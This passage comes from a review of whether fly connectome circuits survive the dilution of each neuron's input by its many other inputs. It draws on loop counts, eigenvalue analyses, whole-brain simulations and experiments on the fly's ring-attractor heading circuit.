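Recordings suggest that neurons in the same region are far from independent. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, predicted each neuron's firing from a weighted sum of other neurons' activity. In a recording of 1,485 neurons in the mouse hippocampus, the best single predictor explained 17% of the median neuron's variability, and the best 15 explained half. If all the other neurons had contributed equally and independently, each would have explained less than 0.1%. In the roundworm *C. elegans*,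 five predictors were typically enough to account for a neuron's correlations with all the other neurons, and they explained 62% of its variability.

These results show that a short list of neurons can predict a neuron's activity well, but those neurons need not cause it. Lynn chose them for how well they predicted the activity, without knowing which neurons were connected, and notes that the weights may reflect shared influences. In such a list, one good predictor can replace dozens of inputs that fire along with it.

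### Silent inputs and thresholds

Worden wonders about the purpose of inputs that hardly fire. They could respond to a different stimulus, as a Kenyon cell does when it is silent for one odour but fires for another. The connectome includes their synapses whether or not they fire.

The background in the formula depends on K × n, the number of spikes arriving, so inputs that rarely fire add little to it. Suppose 52 inputs each fire ten times a second and the neuron adds up its input over 10 milliseconds. About five spikes arrive in each window, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so one extra spike is 0.44 times as large as the background. If each input fires only twice a second, one spike is about as large as the background.

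Even with identical wiring, an input's influence also depends on the neuron's threshold and on whether its inputs are active together. Suppose a neuron has 53 equal inputs, each independently active half the time, and fires when at least 27 are active. A single input determines whether the neuron fires only when exactly 26 of the other 52 are active, which happens 11% of the time. If ten of the inputs always switch on and off together, that group determines whether the neuron fires about 87% of the time. With a threshold of 50, the neuron would almost never fire, and no single input would make much difference.

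### When excitation and inhibition cancel

So far we have assumed that all inputs push in the same direction. In real neurons, inhibition subtracts from excitation, and the two can nearly cancel. But a dilution factor counts excitatory and inhibitory synapses together, as if their effects added.

The theory of balanced networks began as an attempt to explain why cortical neurons fire irregularly even though they receive thousands of inputs. If the inputs are independent, the fluctuations in their sum should be tiny compared with its mean, and a neuron that receives strong excitation should fire at nearly regular intervals. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky proposed a solution in *Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity* (1996). They found that large networks with sparse but fairly strong connections settle into a state where inhibition cancels most of the excitation,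 without any fine-tuning of the weights. The remaining input has a small mean, but its fluctuations are large enough to make the neuron fire now and then.

As Ahmadian and Miller explain, this requires the strength of a connection to fall as 1/√K when the number of inputs K grows. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 excitatory inputs, each worth 1/√10,000 = 0.01 of the distance from rest to threshold, and each sends one spike in the relevant time. The total excitation is 100 times the distance to threshold, but inhibition cancels nearly all of it. If 100 of the excitatory inputs, or 1%, each send one extra spike, they add enough excitation to cover the full distance and make the neuron fire. If strength fell as 1/K instead, those 100 spikes would cover only 1% of the distance.

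According to *Balanced Dynamics in Strongly Coupled Networks* (2025), Barral and Reyes measured connection strengths directly in real neurons and found that they fell as 1/√K. It is still unknown which scaling fly neurons follow. Waitzmann, Fritz and colleagues (2025) describe it as a modelling choice whether to set a connection's strength by its absolute number of synapses or by its fraction of the neuron's input. The dilution argument assumes that strength depends on the fraction. If the absolute number is the better guide, a connection of ten synapses is as strong on a large neuron as on a small one, even if it makes up a smaller share of the large neuron's input.

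Ahmadian and Miller think that the cortex is only loosely balanced, so that the input left after excitation and inhibition cancel is comparable in size to the excitation and inhibition themselves. Loose balance could also be enough for a fly neuron with about 50 inputs, because the fluctuations in its input are already a large fraction of the mean.

Balanced networks, however, offer little support for a small circuit, because their activity is chaotic. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky's *Chaotic Balanced State in a Model of Cortical Circuits* reports that this activity is extremely sensitive to small differences in the starting state. A single input can therefore change what the network does later, but nobody could predict the change from a diagram of three or four neurons. The average response of a whole population is predictable and follows the external input almost linearly, which fits a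 diagram where each box stands for many neurons.

### A few strong inputs among many weak ones

Other models give individual connections more importance. Measurements in rodents show that most connections between excitatory cortical neurons are weak and a few are very strong. *Computational Implications of Lognormally Distributed Synaptic Weights* (Teramae and Fukai, 2014) reviews this evidence and a theory that the two and their colleagues first published in 2012. A typical connection raises the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.1 to 1 millivolt, but the largest can raise it by about 10 millivolts, half the distance from rest to the firing threshold. In one part of the hippocampus, the strongest 20% of synapses supplied 52% of the total conductance and the weakest half supplied 17%.

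They simulated a neuron with 1,000 excitatory synapses of this kind. The average share is 0.1%, which would suggest extreme dilution by Worden's measure. Yet under the right conditions the neuron's spikes closely followed its strongest input, and the theory fitted the simulations best when they treated the five strongest synapses separately from the other 995.

The weak inputs helped the strongest one control the neuron by providing background activity. With too little background activity, the voltage stayed so low that even the strongest input could not make the neuron fire, and with too much, the neuron fired without it. The strongest input had the most control when the background held the voltage about halfway to threshold. This is an example of stochastic resonance, in which a moderate amount of noise helps a signal get through. The effect did not occur when the input strengths followed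 a bell curve with the same mean and variance.

In a simulated network of 10,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons, the weak connections kept the average voltage near this halfway point without outside input, and spikes travelled in sequences along the strong connections. *Single spikes drive sequential propagation and routing of activity in a cortical network* reports similar roles in another model, where single strong connections passed activity on reliably and weak ones set the level of spontaneous activity and drove inhibition.

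If the fly brain works like this, a diagram of the strong connections could show where signals go, but we would still need the weak ones to explain why they get there. Some evidence suggests that it might work this way. *Emergence of strong connections in branching neurons* reports that in the brains of many animals, a few connections are orders of magnitude stronger than the average. *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (Currier and Clandinin, 2025) found that strong inputs in the fly's visual system have a disproportionately large influence on a neuron's responses. Predictions from the wiring were accurate for some properties, such as the orientation a neuron prefers, but poor for others, such as the size of the area it responds to.

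### How many loops should there be?

Worden counted an average of 300 3-cycles per neuron, while a uniform random network with the same number of neurons and connections would have about two. (With the 139,255 neurons of the published map and 53 inputs each, it would have about one.) Part of the gap must come from neurons with unusually many connections. Johnson and Jones (2015), in *Looplessness in networks is linked to trophic coherence*, capture this with a branching factor:

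α = mean of (in-degree × out-degree) ÷ mean in-degree

It is high when the neurons with many inputs also have many outputs. For random networks with given in- and out-degrees, *Linear stability analysis for large dynamical systems on directed random graphs* (2019) derives the expected total number of loops of length L, which is αᴸ/L. Each loop passes through L neurons, so the average neuron lies on

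αᴸ ÷ N

loops of that length. In a uniform random network α is just the mean in-degree, which gives the figure of two.

With 65,000 neurons, getting 300 3-cycles per neuron would require an α of about 269, or five times the mean in-degree. That is conceivable in a brain where a few neurons have thousands of partners. But the same α would give only 1.1 2-cycles per neuron, and Worden counted 12. Raising α to 883 would give the right number of 2-cycles, but also more than 10,000 3-cycles per neuron. No value of α fits both counts, so highly connected neurons cannot be the whole explanation. The fly brain must have extra two-way connections, as *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* found with its shuffled networks.

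Not all nervous systems have a surplus of loops. *Local structure of directed networks* (2007) reports that *C. elegans* has less than half as many short loops as random networks with the same in- and out-degrees, even though its neurons are strongly clustered if one ignores the direction of the connections.

### Adding up the loops

A signal travels around all of a neuron's loops at once, and it is hard to tell from the number of loops alone how much of the signal comes back. Worden argues that almost none does, since the dilution product of a typical 3-cycle is less than a millionth. But if his averages apply to individual loops, the 300 3-cycles through an average neuron together return about 300 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.3% of its input, and the 12 2-cycles return 12 × 0.002 = 2.4%. The combined feedback from the 2-cycles is therefore slightly larger than an average single input, which is small but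 much larger than the product for a single loop.

Even these sums leave out feedback that spreads through a group. In a group of 100 neurons that all excite one another and themselves, suppose each supplies 1% of every neuron's input. If one neuron sends out a signal, 0.01³, or a millionth, of it returns along any one 3-cycle. But there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 three-step routes back to that neuron, so 1% returns in total. Each of the other 99 neurons also receives 1%, so the group as a whole still has the entire signal, although each loop returns very little of it.

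Eigenvalues measure this kind of collective feedback. Put all the input shares into a matrix M, with a minus sign for inhibitory inputs. If x is a pattern of activity across the neurons and

M x = λ x

then one step through the wiring returns the same pattern multiplied by λ, the eigenvalue. After t steps its size has changed by a factor of λᵗ. For the group of 100, the pattern in which all neurons are equally active has λ = 1, so it never fades. The same is true of any network with only excitatory inputs, because each neuron's shares add up to 1.

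Kopel (2026), in *Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis*, calculated the eigenvalues of a wiring map of 166,700 neurons in the male fly's brain and nerve cord. The largest had a magnitude of about 0.91, but the patterns with the largest eigenvalues were misleading. Each belonged to a pair of light-sensing cells in the eye. These cells had only 2 to 43 input synapses included in the calculation, so each cell supplied a very large share of its partner's counted input. Their main input is light, which a wiring diagram does not include.

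Kopel then treated every neuron with fewer than 342 input synapses, the median, as if it had 342. The largest eigenvalue fell to 0.835. Its pattern was spread over a group of inhibitory neurons in the ellipsoid body, with an effective number of about 97 by the same formula as for inputs. In this model, the pattern keeps 58% of its strength after three steps, while a signal that travels around a typical 3-cycle in Worden's data keeps less than a millionth. Of the 20 leading patterns, 19 extended over more than 20 neurons. (An analysis of the female fly's brain, *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, also found that small, independent groups of neurons best describe the dynamics.)

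The fly's wiring can support strong feedback, but mostly through groups of neurons too large for a circuit diagram with one neuron per box. Much of the rest may not depend on particular circuits. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) finds that in a model of the fly larva's brain, the number and strength of each neuron's connections largely determine the overall size of the response. The exact wiring matters for where inputs go and for patterns in the mushroom body.

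Eigenvalues calculated from shares can't show how strong the feedback really is, because dividing by each neuron's total input fixes how strongly that neuron responds, whatever the real strength of its synapses. If synapses were 20% more effective than Kopel's model assumes, the eigenvalue of 0.835 would rise to 1 and the pattern would no longer die away. Determining the real strength of the feedback requires measurements of activity.

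### What a diagram owes its missing inputs

Worden's numbers are compatible with small dominant circuits, but he is right that someone who draws a circuit with only two of 50 inputs should explain what the other 48 do. They might be silent, or steady enough for the threshold to offset them. Inhibition might cancel them, or they might vary independently and mostly average out.

Leaving out weak connections can also distort a model in ways that are easy to miss. Kopel followed an imaginary walker that moves from neuron to neuron, choosing each step in proportion to the number of synapses. With every connection included, the walker spent 0.4% of its time in a set of eleven neurons in the nerve cord. When Kopel dropped all connections with fewer than five synapses, the figure rose to 12.8%. These neurons send most of their output to targets outside the map. They make 299 synapses onto the rest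 of the network, but only 43 of these belong to connections with at least five synapses, so after the weaker connections were dropped, the walker could enter the set easily but rarely left.

The uneven neuron shows why synapse counts cannot provide the explanation. Suppose a diagram includes its two strong inputs, which fire together, and omits the 48 weak ones. For the same synapse counts, the combined variation of the weak inputs is only a tenth of the signal if they vary independently, but two thirds if they rise and fall together.

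## Simulations run on the fly's wiring diagram

A simulation sends activity through all the connections together, so it can show whether a few neurons stand out when the rest of the brain is included, whereas a synapse count describes only one neuron or loop at a time. Several groups have simulated fly connectomes. They convert synapse counts into connection strengths in different ways, and that choice largely determines how much dilution matters.

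### Small groups in a linear model

In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil and colleagues define the "effectome" as the full set of effects that neurons have on one another, as opposed to the synapses that join them. They propose to measure it by stimulating neurons with randomly varying light and recording how other neurons respond. Nobody can do this for a whole brain at once, so they used the connectome to identify which groups of neurons to measure first.

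1. They put the synapse count of every connection with at least five synapses into a matrix W.
2. They gave each count a sign. Neurons that probably release acetylcholine or dopamine got a plus, and neurons that probably release GABA, glutamate, serotonin or octopamine got a minus.
3. They multiplied the whole matrix by one number to keep activity from growing without limit. If r is the activity of all the neurons, the next step is then rₜ₊₁ = W rₜ.
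4. They calculated the eigenvectors of W, the patterns of joint activity that its eigenvalues belong to, and ranked them with the slowest to fade first.

Every neuron has a loading in each pattern, which measures how strongly the neuron takes part. A pattern's power is the sum of its squared loadings, and the researchers counted how many neurons hold 75% of it.

| Rank of pattern | Neurons needed, on average | Share of the brain |
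|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | about 50 | under 0.05% |
| 10 to 100 | about 500 | under 0.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | about 1,500 | under 1.25% |

The top pattern needs only five neurons, which inhibit one another in the lobula plate, a part of the visual system that processes motion. Two of them, VCH and DCH, receive signals about back-to-front motion at the opposite eye, and two others receive signals about the same motion at the eye on their own side. In a simulation, VCH and DCH stayed active when the motion reached only the opposite eye, but the others suppressed them when it reached both. The circuit could therefore compare motion across the two eyes. Other researchers had already analysed it in a study of the optic lobe. The 45th pattern needs 21 neurons, mostly in the ellipsoid body. These also inhibit one another, and in simulation the one with the strongest input silenced the rest.

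Five neurons is about the size of a textbook circuit. But the 1,000th eigenvalue is still about a tenth of the first, so no handful of patterns accounts for most of the brain's activity. Pospisil and colleagues conclude that the brain works through many small, mostly independent circuits. Only 10% of the top 1,000 patterns are located mainly in one brain region.

The ranking assumes that every neuron receives its own random input, that effects add linearly, and that an effect is proportional to the number of synapses. The researchers analysed a more realistic neuron model and found that the last assumption holds only if neurons differ little in voltage, time constants and similar properties. They call this assumption untested, but count the rediscovery of known circuits as mild support for it.

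A further reason for caution is that which small group stands out depends on the rule for passing signals on. W contains raw synapse counts, which favours neurons with very many synapses. Kopel's calculation with input shares, described earlier, instead put a group with an effective size of about 97 neurons at the top. A later study, *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (Kopel, 2026), found that a random walk along the synapses singles out the fly's heading system as a nearly closed group in three connectomes, but that a linear model with excitation and inhibition does not.

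### A spiking model of the whole brain

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates 127,400 neurons with a firing threshold, which the linear model lacks. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires when its voltage reaches −45. An incoming spike raises or lowers the voltage in proportion to the number of synapses, and the voltage then leaks back towards rest. The researchers took every constant from earlier work except the strength of each synapse, which they set to 0.275 millivolts. All neurons are silent until the experimenter drives some of them.

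With these settings, one spike raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts per synapse, because the push from a spike fades in about 5 milliseconds while the voltage takes about 20 to respond. A single spike would need about 160 synapses to fire a resting neuron, but an input neuron that fires 100 times a second could do it alone with about 50. Connections of five or more synapses average 12.6, so most neurons need several active inputs to fire. A neuron's total number of synapses does not enter this calculation, so silent inputs do not weaken the effect of active ones.

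The first test of the model was feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model activated MN9, along with about 45 other neurons at the weakest stimulation and about 455 (0.36% of the brain's neurons) at the strongest. With the weights shuffled among the connections, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 simulations.

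The simulations then activated and silenced the 200 most responsive neurons one by one. Of the neurons that responded to sugar, 47 could activate MN9 on their own, and 14 of those also lowered MN9's firing by at least a fifth when silenced individually. Silencing a single neuron had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak. With a strong signal, other routes made up for the loss.

Experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions:

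| Prediction | Result in flies |
|---|---|
| Activating any of 11 cell types extends the proboscis | 10 of 11 did |
| Activating any of 95 other types does not | 91 of 95 did not |
| Silencing any of six neurons weakens the response to water | 5 of 6 did |
| Silencing any of five others does not | 4 of 5 did not |
| Ir94e taste neurons, which others had thought attractive, suppress feeding | They did, but not against strong sugar |

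Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of their model's 164 predictions agreed with experiment. The first two rows of the table account for 106 of these predictions, and most of the cell types in them had no effect. A model that always predicted "no effect" would have scored 87% on those rows, while the real model scored 95%. The real model predicted eleven effects there and was right about ten, which is more impressive than the overall percentage. Its accuracy on the other 58 predictions was 84%.

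*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) describes a later re-run of the original model with 139,248 neurons and a few changed transmitter signs. The re-run fully reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results from the original, partly reproduced 3, and failed to reproduce 2.

### The grooming circuit

Grooming provides the best evidence for a small circuit in these simulations. When touch-sensitive neurons in a fly's antennae fire, the fly cleans its antennae. Earlier experiments had traced the pathway from these neurons through two kinds of interneuron, aBN1 and aBN2, to two kinds of descending neuron, aDN1 and aDN2. Shiu and colleagues activated 147 of the touch neurons in their model and searched all 127,400 neurons for those that control aDN1. Only four others could activate it, two of them barely. Only three others lowered its firing by more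 than 20% when silenced, and these were aBN1, a member of the aBN2 class and aDN2. The search therefore recovered the important parts of the known pathway.

The model also showed that a diagram of direct connections can mislead. Two groups of touch neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, make 103 and 78 synapses onto aBN1, respectively, so a diagram would show two arrows of similar thickness. In the model, JO-CE activated aBN1 strongly and JO-F did not, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The model suggests that this is because JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1. Silencing those three in the simulation allowed JO-F to activate aBN1, though nobody has tried this in a fly. A diagram that left them out would get the effect of JO-F wrong.

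### Adding the missing background

Worden's objection concerns the noise from a neuron's other inputs, but in Shiu's model, inputs that aren't driven add no noise. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that objection. The researchers kept all of Shiu's constants but used BANC, a connectome that joins the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They chose 15 pathways with known roles and wrote down the criteria for success before running the tests. Seven passed, and all seven failed when the researchers rewired the network while keeping each neuron's number of connections the same.

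In the silent network, stimulating a source drove an identified neuron if the source supplied about 2% or more of that neuron's input. LPLC2, a group of visual neurons that detect approaching objects, supplies 6.5% of the input to the giant fiber, the neuron that triggers escape. Stimulating LPLC2 made the giant fiber fire at 44.7 spikes per second. Another group, LC4, supplies 2.2% and drove the giant fiber only when stimulated more strongly. Sources that supplied 0.03% or less of a neuron's input never drove it.

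These percentages describe whole groups of source neurons. The median single connection in Worden's data has a share of 0.7%, so three or more such connections could together pass the 2% threshold. The threshold is also only a rule of thumb, because the model's connection strengths depend on synapse counts. When the researchers strengthened the giant fiber's own connection to a jump muscle's motor neuron, the motor neuron began to follow the giant fiber only when that connection reached 7.9% of the motor neuron's input.

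They then gave every neuron random background input and compared the firing of each target with its firing under background alone.

| Background input, per second | Giant fiber, driven by LPLC2 | Front-leg neurons, driven by DNg12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 spikes | 24.5 above control | 9.8 above control |
| 5 spikes | 14.2 | 8.5 |
| 10 spikes | 5.2 | 6.1 |

DNg12 is a group of 45 neurons that triggers grooming with the front legs. Its pathway was the only one still working at 20 spikes per second. The sugar pathway to MN9 supplies 7.6% of MN9's input through 38 relay neurons, but it had already fallen below its threshold at 2 spikes per second.

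So background activity can mask a real pathway, as Worden suspects, but it does not mask all of them, and input share alone does not predict which ones it masks. Uniform random input is a crude substitute for the activity of a living brain.

The sugar pathway was weak even before the background was added. Driving the sugar neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9 fire in all of Shiu's simulations but in none of Minnick's. Part of the reason may be that the BANC network has about 207 synapses per neuron, while FlyWire has 391. A model that gives each synapse a fixed strength will respond more weakly on a map with fewer synapses. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) similarly reports that models of the heading circuit can break when researchers switch reconstructions.

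### Influence on muscles and glands

The researchers who built BANC chose the opposite rule for connection strength. Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, set each weight to the connection's share of the target's input, which is Worden's dilution factor. They inject a steady signal s into some source neurons and let activity spread until it settles at

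r = W r + s

If W is scaled so that activity settles, the solution is r = s + Ws + W²s + W³s + …. The term W³s sums every three-step route from the source, each weighted by its dilution product. The influence score is the logarithm of a target's activity r, plus a constant.

Bates and colleagues calculated about 24 billion of these scores, one for each pair of neurons. Most groups of effector neurons, which control muscles, glands and internal organs, receive their strongest influence from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. For example, sensors in the pharynx have the strongest influence on the motor neurons of the pharynx. When the pharynx muscles move, they change what the sensors detect, which completes a loop through the body. Worden's counts leave out such loops because part of the path is not made of neurons.

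Sensors farther away and neurons running between the brain and nerve cord also link these local loops, but more weakly. The mushroom body and the central complex, the fly's navigation centre, have little influence on effector neurons, and the researchers suggest that they supervise behaviour without being essential to most of it. Control is therefore local and distributed, with no single dominant circuit.

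The scores can rank sources for a given target, but a highly ranked source may not control that target. They also leave out sign, so an inhibitory route counts as much as an excitatory one. JO-F's direct connection to aBN1 and the inhibition that cancels it would both raise JO-F's score. The researchers write that the scores "are no substitute for experiments".

### Connection counts or exact wiring?

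When simulated activity stays within a small group of neurons, the reason may be the exact wiring or just the number and strength of each neuron's connections. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, by Stavros Therianos, separates these explanations in the brain of a fly larva. The model has 2,825 neurons, 109,438 connections and no fitted settings for individual neurons. Therianos compared it with 1,000 shuffled versions that kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs and its total outgoing weight.

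The shuffled networks reproduced about 96 to 98% of the overall response, such as how strongly the network amplifies a signal and how many independent patterns it can hold. (For amplification, this follows partly from what the shuffling preserved.) But they differed greatly in where activity went. When Therianos fed random signals into the neurons that receive input from outside the core network, these shares of it became active:

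| Wiring | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Real | 20% |
| Shuffled, keeping connection counts between cell classes | 39% |
| Shuffled, keeping each neuron's connection numbers | 67% |
| Fully random | 100% |

The difference was greatest for the Kenyon cells of the mushroom body. Only 6.5% of them became active with the real wiring, compared with 95% when the shuffling preserved only the cell classes. The mushroom body contains 8% of the neurons but held 44% of the weight in the network's four leading patterns, which Therianos used to measure which neurons drive the dynamics. In the shuffled networks, it held 21% on average.

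In this model, the exact wiring keeps four fifths of the network quiet, which removes much of the background activity you would expect from the connection counts. The active fifth still contains 561 neurons, far more than any circuit diagram shows.

The model ignores whether connections excite or inhibit, but the confinement also appeared in 20 tests with randomly assigned signs. The shuffling did not preserve each neuron's total incoming weight, and restoring it recovered about 37% of the effect. Therianos also withdrew two claims after stricter tests. One was that the wiring gives the lateral horn, another smell centre, an unusual role in the leading patterns, but random groups of the same size had equally unusual roles.

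### What the wiring leaves out

None of these models contains measured synaptic strengths, and the values chosen in their place can reverse a conclusion. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, simulated learning in the mushroom body with the real connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons and with shuffled ones. Odour memory was more accurate with the real wiring, by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. This held even when Liu tuned each wiring separately. But when Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from flies, memory was more accurate with the shuffled wiring, also by 0.09.

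The outcome depended on which subtype of Kenyon cell responds to odours, which the connectome does not show. With the mix of subtypes that recordings suggest, the model with real wiring could not learn at all, which points to a fault in the model. Other conclusions held in every test, including the benefit of separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment. Shiu's and Minnick's comparisons use the same settings for the real and altered wiring, so they show that the real wiring works better with those settings, but not that it would with others.

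Some signals don't pass through the synapses in the wiring diagram. The giant fiber makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the jump motor neurons, and these had no effect in Minnick and colleagues' simulation. In a real fly, direct electrical junctions carry the signal. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that a model without these junctions will miss many parallel pathways.

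Neurons also release neuropeptides, chemical messengers that can act at a distance. A neuron type called Usnea has a strong effect on feeding in flies, but Shiu's model predicts that it has none. When the researchers blocked a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, but only in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. Usnea probably affects feeding through neuropeptides, which the model does not include.

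Even the sign of a chemical synapse can be wrong in these simulations. In the fly, the APL neuron inhibits Kenyon cells and keeps their responses sparse, but the transmitter prediction that Minnick and colleagues used makes it excitatory. An odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells in their model, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. Silencing one of the two APL cells lowered this only to 61%. To get a realistic response, they had to reduce the output of a class of excitatory neurons earlier in the smell pathway to 15% of its original strength.

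A neuron's effect can also change with the state of the brain. Inhibition does nothing in a network that is already silent, which is probably why Shiu's model doesn't reproduce the effect of Phantom, an inhibitory neuron that triggers feeding in flies. Phantom connects to a second inhibitory neuron, so it may work by releasing the feeding pathway from inhibition. With identical wiring, activating the steering neuron DNa02 in Minnick's simulation increased the drive to the legs on its own side when the rest of the network was silent, but reduced it when there was background activity.

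## Experiments that activate or silence neurons in living animals

A living fly has the electrical junctions, neuropeptides and background activity that simulations leave out. If activating a few of its neurons changes its behaviour predictably, the rest of the brain has not diluted their signal so much that it has no effect. The fly's heading circuit is a good test because it is a recurrent loop of the kind that Worden expects dilution to disrupt, yet it can sustain a signal for several seconds.

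### How a ring of neurons holds a heading

Each of the circuit's compass neurons (EPG neurons) takes input from one wedge of the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped part of the central complex. At any moment, only the neurons in one part of the ring are active, forming a "bump" about 100° wide. The bump moves around the ring as the fly turns and stays in place when the fly stops, even in darkness.

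The usual explanation is a ring attractor, a network in which neurons excite others that prefer similar headings and inhibit those that prefer different ones. The excitation sustains the bump of activity, and the inhibition prevents a second bump from forming.

For the bump to follow turns in darkness, something must also move it. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found that a second group, the shift neurons (PEN neurons), could do this. Compass neurons send their output to the protocerebral bridge, a structure shaped like a handlebar, where the bump appears once in each half. Shift neurons carry the signal from there back to the ellipsoid body, but to a position slightly further around the ring. Those from the right half of the bridge are offset in one direction and those from the left half in the other. When the fly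 turns, the group on the side it turns toward fires more and moves the bump in the direction of that group's offset.

In walking flies, shift neurons fired an average of 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns in their preferred direction than during fast turns the other way. When the researchers imaged shift and compass neurons together in the ellipsoid body, the shift neurons' bump ran ahead of the compass neurons' bump by about 21° during the fastest turns, as expected if the shift neurons' bump pulls the other along. The lead was only 7° when they swapped the two fluorescent indicators, which respond at different speeds. A simulation with 54 compass neurons and 18 shift neurons reproduced much of this behaviour, but it needed strong inhibition as well as the excitatory loop.

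### Replacing, weakening and moving the bump

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used light to create an artificial bump of activity in flying flies whose heads were fixed in place. As expected of a ring attractor, the artificial bump replaced the real one, and the circuit then maintained it. According to the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), the original bump died down once the second one appeared, so the ring cannot represent two directions, such as north and southwest, at the same time.

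Turner-Evans and colleagues tested whether the bump depends on the shift neurons. They gave these cells a mutant gene that blocks their output above a certain temperature, and warmed the flies to 31°C. Control flies walked faster in the heat and their bumps grew stronger. Flies with blocked shift neurons walked just as fast, but their bumps were weaker and more variable, and often drifted. The simulation had predicted that the bump would move too little, not that it would drift, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the bump's movement comes from these neurons alone. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) gives clearer evidence that the heading system needs shift neurons to track turns properly in darkness, and that stimulating them moves the heading signal predictably.

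Moving the bump also changes what the fly does. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025) gave shift neurons a receptor for the chemical ATP and puffed ATP onto them while the fly walked in a roughly constant direction. The bump jumped, as if the fly had turned. The fly then usually turned in the direction that would bring the bump back by the shortest route. Just before many of these turns, DNa02, a steering neuron two synapses downstream of the compass neurons, fired a burst of spikes. The bump returned to its original position in 40% of trials, so the heading signal influences steering but does not fully determine it.

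These experiments changed one part of a working brain and left the rest running. They are the fly equivalent of swapping the output of four attention heads in GPT-2 small. They show that this loop controls the heading signal despite its other inputs.

### How few neurons are enough?

Theorists long assumed that a ring attractor needs many neurons. In a small ring, the bump should slide towards a few favoured positions whenever the fly stops, and slow turns should fail to move it. In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) looked for these faults in flies walking in darkness and found no sign of them. When a fly stopped, its bump usually stayed where it was, sometimes for several seconds.

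They then showed mathematically that even a very small ring can hold any heading if its connections have the right strength. In their model, N neurons have evenly spaced preferred headings θ, and the connection from neuron k to neuron j has weight

Wⱼₖ = J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

J_I is inhibition that reaches every neuron equally, and J_E sets how strongly neurons with similar headings excite one another. Each neuron's activity decays over time, and input from the other neurons replaces it. This input is their activity multiplied by these weights and divided by N.

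Take six neurons spaced 60° apart, with three neighbours active. To move the bump slightly, raise the third neuron's activity by 1 and lower the first's by 1. The broad inhibition cancels, because one neuron gains what the other loses. The feedback to the third neuron is

J_E × (cos 0° − cos 120°) ÷ 6 = J_E × 1.5 ÷ 6 = J_E ÷ 4

If J_E is exactly 4, this feedback replaces what leaks away and the bump stays in its new position. The shift fades if J_E is smaller and grows if it is larger. Noorman and colleagues found that a ring of N neurons has N − 3 values of J_E that keep the bump in its new position. For six neurons, these values are 12, 4 and 2.4, for bumps of two, three and four active neurons respectively. At each value, feedback among the active neurons has an eigenvalue of 1 for small shifts of the bump.

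Using so few neurons makes a circuit sensitive to noise and to errors in tuning. The fly's circuit has more than six neurons, but models of it can be just as sensitive. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* describes networks trained to hold a heading using the wiring of four flies. Their errors were between 0.3° and 1.6°, but changing every weight by 1% raised the error to between 10° and 28° in the networks tested. Training with noise made them less fragile but also less accurate. In recordings from real flies, by contrast, the heading signal drifts gradually in darkness, so the fly may have ways of keeping its circuit tuned that these models lack.

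Weak connections mattered in these networks too. When the researchers trained networks on a filtered map of one fly and tested them on a version of the same map that kept more weak connections, the error rose to between 13° and 74°. A model that leaves out weak connections can therefore still work as a compass, but its settings may fail once those connections are put back.

The same maps contain 409 to 434 neurons and 15,440 to 28,942 connections of at least three synapses, so a neuron in the circuit receives input from an average of roughly 36 to 71 others within it. The mean dilution factor is between 1.4% and 2.8%, compared with Worden's average of 1.8% for the whole brain. The connections that sustain the bump may be stronger than average, but a circuit with many small input shares can clearly sustain a loop.

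### Testing connections one cell type at a time

A diagram of the heading circuit could still be wrong about which cell types influence which. In *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018) tested 70 pairs of cell types by activating one type with light and imaging calcium, a sign of activity, in the other. They used brains removed from the fly, so the results come from living tissue but not from behaving animals.

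In most models at the time, two cell types counted as connected if their branches overlapped under a light microscope. By this rule, 59 connections were possible among the chosen types, and the researchers could test 43 of them. They used pairs without overlapping branches as controls to learn how large a response could occur without a direct connection.

The real network was sparser than the overlap suggested, especially in the protocerebral bridge. Compass neurons were expected to excite the other cell types that run between the bridge and the rest of the central complex. But activating the compass neurons produced no significant response in any of the five types tested, including the shift neurons. Blocking inhibition with a drug did not reveal a hidden response. The compass neurons did strongly activate the Δ7 neurons, each of which spans the whole bridge, and activating the Δ7 neurons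 affected several of the other types. The researchers concluded that Δ7 neurons may be a bottleneck through which much of the heading signal passes.

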